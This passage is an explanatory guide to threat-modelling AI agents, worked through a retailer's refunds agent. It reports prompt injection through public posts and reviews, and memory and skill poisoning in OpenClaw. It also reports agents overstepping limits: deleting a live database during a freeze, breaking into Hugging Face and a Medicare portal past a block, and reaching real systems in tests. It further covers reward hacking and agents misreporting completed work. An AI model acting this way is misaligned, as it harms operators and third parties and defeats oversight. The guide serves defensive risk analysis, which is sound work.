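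These risks add up in OpenClaw, an agent that takes requests through messaging apps, keeps long-term memory, runs commands on its host computer and gains new abilities from its many plug-ins, called skills. *Taming OpenClaw*, a threat analysis by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), assumes that the model and the host computer are sound, but still finds serious weaknesses at every stage from start-up to execution.

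In one demonstration, a malicious skill replaced a legitimate one without any visible sign, so an ordinary request produced whatever output the attacker had chosen. In another, a false rule planted in the agent's memory made it refuse harmless requests in later sessions. Legitimate skills can also expose keys and tokens by handling them carelessly. OpenClaw users can turn off the signature checks that confirm who published a plug-in, as well as the sandbox that isolates commands from the rest of the computer. Threat modellers should assume that any safeguard users can turn off is off until someone has checked.

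Deng and colleagues cite a separate audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed agent skills. An operator who picked ten of these skills at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.74^10) of getting at least one vulnerable skill. Popular skills may be safer than random ones, and most vulnerabilities are accidental rather than planted. Still, the calculation suggests that removing unused skills helps more than reviewing each skill slightly better. The demonstrations were deliberate tests, so they don't show how often attackers succeed against ordinary OpenClaw users.

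### How one agent affects the others

An agent that relies on another agent's output also acts on its mistakes. In the retailer's case, if an attacker fools the refunds agent, the agent writes "damaged on arrival, refund approved" in the refund record. If the chat can see that record when it looks up the order, it may offer the customer a replacement as well. The false claim now looks like the shop's own finding, and switching off the refunds agent would not remove it from the record.

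ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an ordinary fault leaves a group of agents open to attack. The agents keep replanning and handing each other unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some calls fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented results that others accept as true. One agent then selects a malicious outside tool, whose instructions spread through messages that the other agents trust. An investigator who started from the malicious tool would miss the original fault.

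The agencies recommend requiring several agents to approve actions of moderate importance. This can help, but it helps less when the agents' errors are correlated. Suppose a false ticket fools one agent 10% of the time. If three agents erred independently, it would fool all three only once in a thousand attempts. But three copies of the same model that read the same ticket will tend to make the same mistake, so the ticket could fool all three close to 10% of the time. Checking the ticket against something the attacker didn't write, such as the courier's delivery scan, provides more protection than having two more agents read it.

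### Running up costs and exhausting a service

An attacker can also do damage with a sponge attack, which uses inputs that make an agent consume unusual amounts of computing, memory or paid calls. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the name "Denial of Cash" for attacks that run up the operator's bill, for instance through loops or needlessly long outputs.

Agents are particularly exposed because the harness typically sends the whole input again at every step. If each step adds *t* tokens, a task with *n* steps sends this many tokens in total:

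*t* + 2*t* + … + *nt* = *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

If each step adds an amount of text *t* and resends all the earlier text, an agent that takes four steps to issue a refund sends 10*t*. If a confusing ticket keeps it going for 40 steps, it sends 820*t*, which is 82 times as much text for ten times the steps. Many providers charge less for repeated text, which reduces the difference in cost, but a limit on the number of tickets would still leave most of the cost uncontrolled.

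The attacker may only want to cause delay. If the refunds agent can process 1,000 tickets a day and someone files 5,000 false ones overnight, every genuine request behind them waits five days. The posting account makes this easier because it opens tickets in response to public posts, so the attacker never has to use the retailer's website.

Deng and colleagues showed that OpenClaw could also overload its own host. They built a chain of scripts from steps that each looked harmless, so a check that examines one command at a time would approve every step. Running the chain drove the computer to full load and disrupted its service.

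A thief who steals the retailer's key for the model can spend the retailer's money without sending the agent anything. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that held fake cloud credentials. Over six days, six machines stole 53 of them and tried each one on a paid model service within ten seconds of stealing it. At that speed, an employee who notices an exposed key and cancels it a few minutes later is too late to prevent its first use.

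Attackers can use stolen keys to pay for further thefts. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, Amazon found attackers' agents taking model keys from exposed AI applications in October and early November 2026. The agents tested the keys and used them to pay for the search for more. Amazon learned this from the agents' own records, and cautioned that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target named there. This spending would not appear in the retailer's agent logs, so someone has to compare those logs with the provider's bill.

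### From a public post to a refund

A stranger's public post can cause a refund even though every check succeeds, because each system verifies only that the request carries a valid key from the shop's own software.

If the payment software always returns money to the original card, a customer with a real order is the person most likely to profit. She could buy a €480 coat, complain in public that it arrived torn, and keep both the coat and the refund. She doesn't need a hidden instruction, because the agent is meant to accept reasonable complaints. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that returns fraud is already one of the most common methods of organised retail crime, and that criminals use AI to make images that support false claims. Unit 42 cites an average cost of $700,000 per $1 billion in sales, or 0.07%, for all organised retail crime.

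With injection, the possible attackers also include people who have no order and only want to hurt the shop, since they could try to trigger refunds to other customers. SureBright's *Agent Hijacking 101* (2026) describes how researchers built a working test shop and steered its agent with instructions in a customer review. The post is a vendor's summary and gives no basis for estimating how often this would work on the retailer. But a review and a public reply have the same place on the map, because anyone can write either one and the shop's own software delivers it to a model.

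The retailer's entries for the refunds agent cover both kinds of attacker, along with threats that reach the payment software without involving the model:

| Cause | Path | Harm | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone posts a false complaint or an instruction in public | Public post → posting account → ticket → refunds agent → refund | Refunds of up to €500 each, with no limit on their number | Several refunds trace back to one social media account |
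| A customer invents damage and attaches a generated photo | Chat → ticket → refunds agent → refund | The customer keeps the goods and the money | Claims on different orders share a photo or the same wording |
| A delivery note contains an instruction | Order database → refunds agent → e-mail | Fraudulent messages or personal data leave from the shop's address | An e-mail goes to an address that is not on the order |
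| A thief steals the payment key, or a shared key that includes its rights | Key → payment software | Refunds that no safeguard around the model can stop | The payment log shows a refund with no matching call in the agent's log |
| Software relies on an old permission decision | Withdrawn permission → stored approval → refund | Payments continue after staff think they have stopped them | A refund is dated after the withdrawal |
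| A supplier's tool, description or library changes | Update → model's input or agent's server → calls | Stolen credentials or misdirected actions | The tool list or version differs from the approved one |
| A supplier loses the retailer's token | Supplier → order records | Theft of customer data, including any passwords in it | A connection exports far more records than usual |
| Another agent passes on a false statement | Ticket or record → refunds agent → new record → chat | One mistake leads to several payments or promises | The reason for a refund matches nothing the customer wrote |
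| Someone floods the queue or prolongs tasks | Tickets → refunds agent → model | Genuine refunds wait, and model charges rise | The oldest ticket's age or the average number of steps rises sharply |
| A thief steals the key for the model | Key → model provider | Charges for work that the retailer never requested | The provider's bill exceeds the usage in the retailer's logs |

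## Actions beyond the task when nobody is attacking

The refunds agent can lose money even if every ticket is honest and every key is safe. Its threat model should separate four causes:

- Misread instruction: the agent acts on a reading of its instructions that the operator did not intend.
- Shortcut: the agent meets the goal as someone stated it, in a way that defeats its purpose.
- Accumulated error: small mistakes build on one another over a long run.
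- Unknown access: the agent uses access that the operator did not know it had.

One incident can have several of these causes, but each needs its own entry because the remedies differ. A clearer system prompt may prevent a misreading, but it won't remove a forgotten permission.

### Misread instructions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was testing Replit's programming agent in an experiment that lasted 12 days, according to NDTV. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which bars any changes to the software, but the agent deleted his production database, which held live data. It then told him that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself and suspected that the agent had made up its answer or had no information about the recovery options. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function that covers database changes but refers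 to the "development environment", so it is unclear whether the function would have restored live data.

These accounts don't establish why the model issued the deletion command. It may have treated the command as compatible with the freeze, or the freeze may have had too little influence on its output after a long conversation. In either case, the freeze was only text in the model's input. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollbacks and added a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is the strongest of these changes because it is a deterministic limit.

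*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in more detail. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with six agents built on OpenClaw, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a lasting memory, an e-mail account and access to the chat service Discord, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. The researchers were trying to break the agents, so most of the 11 main cases involve someone pushing for a bad result. The study was designed to show which failures can happen and gives no failure rates.

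In one case, a researcher asked an agent she did not own to delete an e-mail containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting messages, but she kept pressing, and it eventually offered to reset its whole e-mail setup. She approved. The reset cut off the agent's access to its mail, and its owner had to reinstall the software. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website.

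Whether a request has a clear end point can matter as much as what it asks for. A researcher told an agent to check its files until nothing had changed, and it stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked it to keep a timestamp current and watch for it going stale. The agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. The researcher had designed the second request to cause a loop, but an employee could easily write one like it by accident.

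For each standing instruction, the threat model should record the exact wording, any other readings it allows, and what the software would block if the agent acted on the worst of them. The first sign of a misreading is often an action that nobody requested, or a report of success that conflicts with another system's records. Staff need to check the payment log or the mail server because the agent's own report may be wrong.

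### Shortcuts

Developers train many models with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a high score, but the score only approximates what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that learned to circle the same targets for points in a boat-racing game without finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. A deployed agent can take similar shortcuts when its instructions give it a target to meet.

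The largest known case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit flaws in software. Agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

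METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI says a main reason for the attack was to look up solutions online, but METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

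METR's inquiry was independent, and OpenAI did not pay for it, but it had limits. The investigators spent six days on site and focused on 7 to 13 July. They used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The general account is still fairly reliable because OpenAI's own report agrees with most of it. The scorer is the most useful detail for an operator because an agent may act on a wrong guess about how its operator measures success, so checking the official target for loopholes won't reveal every shortcut.

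In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine visited a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way past the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. This case is closer to office work than the Hugging Face attack because the agent only had to answer a research question, and nobody had asked it to break into anything.

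Agents are more likely to take shortcuts when a task is impossible, but they also take them when an honest solution exists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found both patterns in a security test that same summer. Its *Incident Report* says that a faulty prompt sometimes made the task look unsolvable within the rules, and that some agents broke the rules even when they had all the instructions they needed.

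The threat model should record the goal as the model receives it, the purpose behind it, and the easiest ways to meet the goal without serving the purpose. It should also record what the agent can do when it gets stuck. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken. An operator can help by giving the agent a tool that hands the task to staff and by counting a hand-over as a proper result. Two early signs of a shortcut are repeated attempts after a refusal, and results that improve against the target while complaints about the same work increase.

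### Errors that accumulate

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The agent, which they called Claudius, could take notes, search the web and talk to customers on the office's Slack chat (Willison, *Project Vend*). Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

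Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but it lost money over time. In a later post, Anthropic said that employees had goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Their goading makes the losses an imperfect example of failure without an attacker, although real customers also ask for discounts. Claudius also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

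A shop can fail this way without any single disastrous decision, because each discount costs little and the bankruptcy rule is triggered only after the money has gone. A rule that compared each price with what the shop had paid for the item would have detected a loss at the first sale.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 with better tools, and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable, but that the agent still made legal errors and could still be manipulated. Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, but it is enough to show that operators shouldn't treat the first shop's losses as typical of newer systems.

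Mistakes cost more when an agent saves them and uses them again. Suppose an agent makes a new mistake in 1% of its steps. If each mistake spoils only its own step, a run of 50 steps contains half a faulty step on average. If the agent instead writes the mistake in its notes and relies on it from then on, step *i* is faulty whenever any step up to that point contained a mistake. The expected number of faulty steps becomes:

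(1 − 0.99¹) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 10.9

The agent is equally reliable at each step in both cases, but the saved mistakes produce about 22 times as many faulty steps. Real agents fall between the two because they correct some of their mistakes.

A long run can also drift from its task. Shapira and colleagues told two agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost very little. By then the agents had designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and one had set up a permanent scheduled job to check for new messages. But length alone is weak evidence of a fault. In an earlier incident, an owner shut down an agent that seemed to be in an endless loop, then learned that a person had been prompting it every few messages.

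The threat model should record how long a run may last, what it saves, and which later runs will use it. It should also include a measure that would reveal drift, such as the profit on each sale. The first sign of drift is usually a trend in that measure, since each action may look reasonable by itself.

### Access the operator did not know about

The retailer's map requires a comparison of an agent's documented access with its tested access, which matters even when the operator trusts everyone who can write to the agent. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests in which their task was to break into fictional companies. Their prompt said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment had left a connection open. When the models found real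 systems, they mostly treated these as part of the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models responded to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic attributes the incidents more to faulty operations than to model misbehaviour. That is a fair explanation of how they began, since the prompt was false, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was a real company.

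AISI made a different mistake. It deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against real people. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win the maintainer's approval. The maintainer refused. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

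The 2026 cases involved different false assumptions about what kept the agents contained:

| Case | What the agents reached | The false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | Public and non-public files on a government statistics site | A research agent with web access would read only what sites offered it |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face's servers, credentials and some private data, and later an OpenAI research cluster | Agents could share an internal software store without using it to reach one another or the internet |
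| Anthropic's tests, from April | Systems at three organisations, including several hundred rows of live data | The test machines had no internet connection |
| AISI's tests, July | A public software project and the people around it | Agents would use an open connection only to download tools |

Agents broke out of a sandbox only in the Hugging Face case, while in the others the connection was already open. An operator should therefore write down each barrier as a testable claim, such as "the refunds agent can reach only these four addresses", and name the person who would notice if the barrier failed.

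The first sign is a connection or login that is not on the map, but someone has to recognise what it means. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this activity was, and the tests resumed.

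The affected organisations were worse at noticing the incidents. Neither of the two that Anthropic managed to contact had detected anything. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach only on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, by e-mailing a mailbox for public tips. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that staff found the e-mail the next day, and that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the e-mail. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says that Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

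### How far the evidence applies to ordinary deployments

Much of this evidence comes from conditions no shop would create. Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI (in the Hugging Face case) told their models to break into something, and ran them without the safeguards that customers get. The models were also among the most capable in existence. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt, it found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold. That is encouraging, but OpenAI measured it on its own product, so a retailer that writes its own harness and system prompt can't assume the same benefit.

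AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs (about 0.004%), a rate roughly 1,900 times lower. The two organisations counted different things in different settings, so neither figure is a usable estimate of a refunds agent's failure rate.

There are also reasons to expect trouble in ordinary deployments. A customer was using Replit's agent, a commercial product, for its intended purpose. The agent that entered the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards, but many offices might set the same task. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An agent that already holds a payment key can cause a loss without any technical skill.

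Ordinary operators also monitor their agents far less than AI developers do. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing old records. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. A shop that keeps partial logs and reads few of them could have many small failures of this kind without knowing, so a lack of reports from such businesses is weak evidence that their agents behave well.

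The retailer can reasonably give low priority to the risk that its refunds agent will discover new software flaws and attack another company. It should give higher priority to failures that require no unusual ability, such as trying again after a refusal, reporting work that did not happen, and leaving a process running.

### The four causes in the refunds agent

A manager might add this line to the agent's system prompt: "Refund customers affected by Monday's late deliveries." She means the €5 delivery charge, but the agent could equally well refund the whole order. If 100 customers had orders averaging €80, the retailer would pay €8,000 instead of €500. Every refund would be well below the €500 per-payment limit.

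A performance target can be just as expensive. Suppose the system prompt requires the agent to close every ticket on the day it arrives. Paying a doubtful claim closes the ticket at once, whereas asking for a photograph leaves it open overnight. If 20 of the 400 daily requests are doubtful and average €80, paying them all could cost the retailer up to €1,600 a day. The agent could also meet the target by rejecting those claims, which would save the retailer money but leave honest customers unpaid.

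| Cause | What could happen | What to record | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The agent refunds whole orders instead of delivery charges | The exact wording, its other readings and the total cost of each | The first few refunds exceed €5 |
| Shortcut | The agent pays or rejects doubtful claims to close tickets on time | The target, its purpose and the route for tickets that must stay open | Tickets close faster, but fewer contain evidence and more customers complain |
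| Accumulated error | The agent accepts one late return, and the refund record makes the next exception more likely | Which old records the agent reads and who can correct them | The average age of refunded orders rises from week to week |
| Unknown access | A test copy of the agent holds the live payment key | Which keys each copy holds and the date of the last test | Refunds appear in the payment log on a day when only the test copy was running |

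The test copy could repeat Anthropic's mistake on a small scale. Staff might load a day's worth of old tickets to try out a new system prompt, believing that the payments are simulated. If the copy uses the live key, the agent will trigger real payments just by following their instructions. With 400 tickets averaging €80, the retailer could pay out €32,000 a second time in one morning.

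## Testing the system and estimating likelihood and damage

The retailer now has several pages of threats and cannot work on all of them at once. To rank them, it needs to estimate how often each will happen and how much harm it can do before somebody stops it. Testing helps estimate the frequency, and simple arithmetic on the system's limits gives the maximum harm. All the retailer's frequencies and costs here are invented.

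### Testing the whole system

The path from a public post to a refund runs through two models and a ticket queue, so testing each model alone would miss it. The retailer should build a copy of all three systems with the same prompts, filters, tools and permissions as the live ones. The copy needs its own keys, dummy customers, retailer-owned mailboxes and the payment company's test service. Before the first run, someone should confirm that the live payment service rejects the test key. Each dummy order can include a unique invented address, so that a search of outgoing messages will show whether any of these addresses have leaked.

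For ordinary cases, staff can remove personal details from old customer messages and draw 1,000 questions at random, so that common questions appear about as often as they do in real use. The person responsible for each policy should write down the acceptable answers before the test. Whoever writes the system prompt shouldn't see these questions, because a prompt adjusted until it passes them may do worse on others. Questions about poisoning or injury need a separate set, since a random thousand might contain only one of them.

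The test copy should also use the live system's settings. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) notes that safety benchmarks often use each question only once, at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. When Broadwater asked models the same questions many times, those with similar scores on such benchmarks could have quite different failure rates.

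Test results for hostile cases depend heavily on who is attacking. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for that model on some office tasks and tried them on others they had held back, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, but the comparison is still useful because only the attacks changed. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the retailer's own system.

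A free attack program is a poor substitute for skilled testers. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attack program, Siren, that other people could download and reproduce, and it rarely succeeded even against an earlier generation of models. The testers also need different levels of access. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify attackers by access, and their categories include people who can only send prompts, people who control a document the model will read, and insiders. The retailer could give one tester a public account, another the ability to write delivery notes, and a third an employee's dashboard login.

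Someone should read the transcripts of successful runs as well as failed ones. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved some hacking exercises by looking up the solutions online. The refunds agent might reject every false claim in a test only because all the dummy fraudsters had the same surname.

### What a clean test allows

Suppose the chat answers all 1,000 ordinary questions correctly. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper 95% bound on the failure rate:

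(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 operations without a complication. For the retailer, the bound is about 3/1,000, or up to about six failures a day at 2,000 conversations a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 6,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one a month would take 180,000.

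The bound holds only if the tests represent real use. Suppose 1% of customers ask about guest orders. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about ten of theirs, and ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% for those customers, or about five failures a day. The tests also have to be independent. If staff ask 50 questions 20 times each, and the chat always handles the same question the same way, they have only 50 independent results. The bound then rises to about 6%, or 120 failed conversations a day.

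Published tests that found no failures need the same caution. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary software allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three would put the leak rate below 0.02%, but each attack built on earlier ones, so the attacks were not independent samples of what other attackers might try. The test also counted only leaks of embedded secrets, and a filter that catches those won't block a reply that gives a false returns period.

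Testers can learn more from the same questions by asking each one repeatedly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each question's probability of failure and found that much of the risk often came from the few questions most likely to fail. They used the ten highest probabilities to predict the worst case in a much larger set of questions. When they used 900 test questions to forecast misuse across 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. That is too rough to set a budget, but the retailer can still fix the system's response to any question that fails once in 50 runs, even if it passed the first time.

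### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose strangers make 20 hostile attempts a day on the refunds agent, and each succeeds with probability 0.5%, the lowest rate for any model in Gray Swan's public contest. In 30 days they make 600 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 95%

On average, three attempts succeed in that time. The chance of at least one success passes 50% within the first week.

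This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the probabilities differ, Jones and colleagues' formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*), which still assumes independence. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and its results show how misleading an average can be. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt but only 80% after 25, so at least one task stayed hard despite repeated attempts, as some of Shade's scenarios did. The retailer should therefore report separate rates for paying a refund, e-mailing a stranger and revealing an address.

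Attempts can also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker's wording works every time and a 99.5% chance that it never works. Someone who sends it 600 times has a 0.5% chance of any success, but if it works, all 600 attempts succeed. The average is still three successes, so the retailer can't tell from the average alone whether to expect frequent small losses or a rare but very large one. Broadwater acknowledges that estimates that assume independence can be too optimistic when outputs are correlated.

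The assumption most likely to fail is that the attack stays the same. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, adapting the attacks roughly doubled the average success rate of the best ones on one small model, from 21.7% to 41.8%. If the retailer's attackers raised their success rate from 0.5% to 5%, their chance of at least one success on any day would be 64%. The analyst should try several rates and see whether any changes the decision.

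### Loss before shutdown

The largest possible loss from wrong payments is easier to calculate than their frequency. Let *r* be the number of payments the software accepts per hour, *v* the largest amount it allows, and *t* the hours until payments stop:

maximum loss = *r* × *v* × *t*

If the refund interface accepts 600 refunds an hour of €500 each and the retailer takes two hours to stop them, the loss can reach €600,000. The two hours include the time needed to notice the problem, decide to act and wait for the stop to take effect. A theft that starts on Saturday evening and goes unnoticed for 36 hours could cost €10.8 million, if the retailer's account held that much.

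This ceiling applies to a thief who has the payment key and can call the interface directly. An attacker who works through the refunds agent has to wait for it to process tickets. If the agent can handle 1,000 a day, two hours of €500 refunds would cost about €42,000.

A total cap of €5,000 a day limits each day's loss to that amount, provided software outside the model enforces it across every key. An incident that continues past midnight could still cost €10,000, and one that lasts a week €35,000. The cap would also interrupt honest refunds. At an average of €80 each, it would stop the agent after 62 refunds, and the rest of the day's 400 requests would have to wait for staff. An attacker could use up the cap each morning just to cause that delay.

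### Comparing ways to rank threats

The retailer needs to estimate both the expected loss from each threat and the worst case before shutdown. Expected loss, the frequency of an event multiplied by its average cost, lets the retailer compare threats in euros and see whether a remedy is worth its price. But if the retailer expects a thief to steal the payment key once in 20 years and take €600,000, the expected loss is €2,500 a month, slightly less than the €2,600 it loses if a program uses the chat for unrelated work one day a month. The retailer can easily pay the second bill but might not survive the theft. Ranking by the worst case separates these threats, but it ignores frequency and could put a very unlikely theft above fraud that happens every day.

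The frequencies of different risks should all be the same kind of estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons between risks become incoherent when some have rule-of-three bounds and others have ordinary estimates.

The same paper adds that pessimism compounds when an analyst multiplies several such bounds together. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound for the chat is six failures a day. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the average estimate of the failure rate is 1/(*n* + 2), or about two failures a day. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for also using what is already known, such as the failure rate of a similar chat, because deliberately cautious figures can lead to bad decisions later. If an analyst ranked the chat by its upper bound of six a day and everything else by a best guess, the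 chat would move up the list merely because someone had tested it.

Many organisations use a likelihood-impact grid. They score each threat on both measures, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the scores or look up the matching colour on the grid. Julian Talbot (2018) defends grids as a way to prompt discussion, keep a workshop on track and get quick results, though he accepts that they can mislead when inexperienced people use them.

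The case against them is mathematical. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A grid can also give the smaller risk the higher score. When frequent events are mild and rare ones severe, it can do worse than random choice. The retailer's threats mostly follow that pattern. Suppose it uses these scores:

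| Score | Frequency | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once a year | Under €1,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 12 times a year | €1,000 to €10,000 |
| 3 | More than 12 times a year | Over €10,000 |

The stolen key scores 1 × 3 = 3. A fault that costs €1,200 twice a year scores 2 × 2 = 4, although its expected loss is €200 a month, less than a tenth of the key's.

The top category also hides differences. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* describes an oil-industry grid that would treat losses of $20 million and $50 billion alike. It summarises a paper whose authors found no published study showing that grids improve decisions. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative assessment instead. Writing a guessed frequency as a number doesn't make it reliable, but staff can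 later compare "two a day" with the incident log, which they can't do with a score of 3. A grid is still good enough for a first workshop, as long as the team replaces the scores with estimates before deciding what to fix.

### OWASP's scoring system

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from CVSS, a standard score from 0 to 10 for the severity of a software flaw, and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March. Its formula is:

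AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

*B* is the CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tools, memory and contact with other agents, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1.00 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

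Suppose the retailer's team gives the path from a public post to a refund a CVSS score of 7.0 and 5.5 points across the ten factors. With a working demonstration and weak safeguards, the result is 8.6, which OWASP calls High. Another team that gave five of those factors a full point instead of half a point would get 9.3, or Critical. If the retailer adds a tested refund cap of €5,000 a day, the first team's score falls by a third, to 5.8, while the most an attacker could take in two hours falls by 88%. The score falls by only a third because OWASP's minimum multiplier for safeguards is 0.67, a provisional figure set by consensus.

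OWASP also warns that the scores only show order, so users shouldn't average them or rank threats by small differences within a severity band. By that rule, five of its first six worked examples tie as Critical, although their CVSS scores range from 7.1 to 9.4. The scoring system is most useful when a minor flaw receives a high final score, because the team then knows to restrict the agent rather than just repair the flaw. The system can't rank the retailer's whole list, since a false promise about returns may involve no software flaw and so have no CVSS score to start from.

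### Harm that money does not measure

A lawyer could estimate the compensation for an injured customer, but that figure covers only what the retailer would pay. For serious harm to people, the retailer should instead set a limit on how often it could accept such an event and compare that limit with the event's estimated frequency.

Suppose two chat conversations a day concern someone in danger. After 1,000 clean tests on messages of this kind, the upper bound is still about two bad answers a year. If the retailer will accept no more than one bad answer in ten years, it would need about 22,000 clean tests to show that the model meets this limit. It is more practical to have software show an approved message, but the retailer still has to test whether the software recognises these conversations.

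For a false accusation or a leaked address, the entry should record who could suffer, how many people could see the information and whether anyone can undo the harm.

Some failures reduce the retailer's expected loss, such as when the refunds agent rejects honest claims written in poor English. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include fairness and accountability among the aims of security for language models, alongside safety and privacy. The team should therefore count customers' losses as well, and test the same claim in fluent and poor English.

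### The retailer's ranked list

The retailer ranks its threats by three rules:

1. Threats that could seriously harm a person come first, with danger to life at the top.
2. Next come threats that could cost more than €25,000 in one incident, in order of their worst case.
3. The rest follow in order of average monthly loss, including losses to customers.

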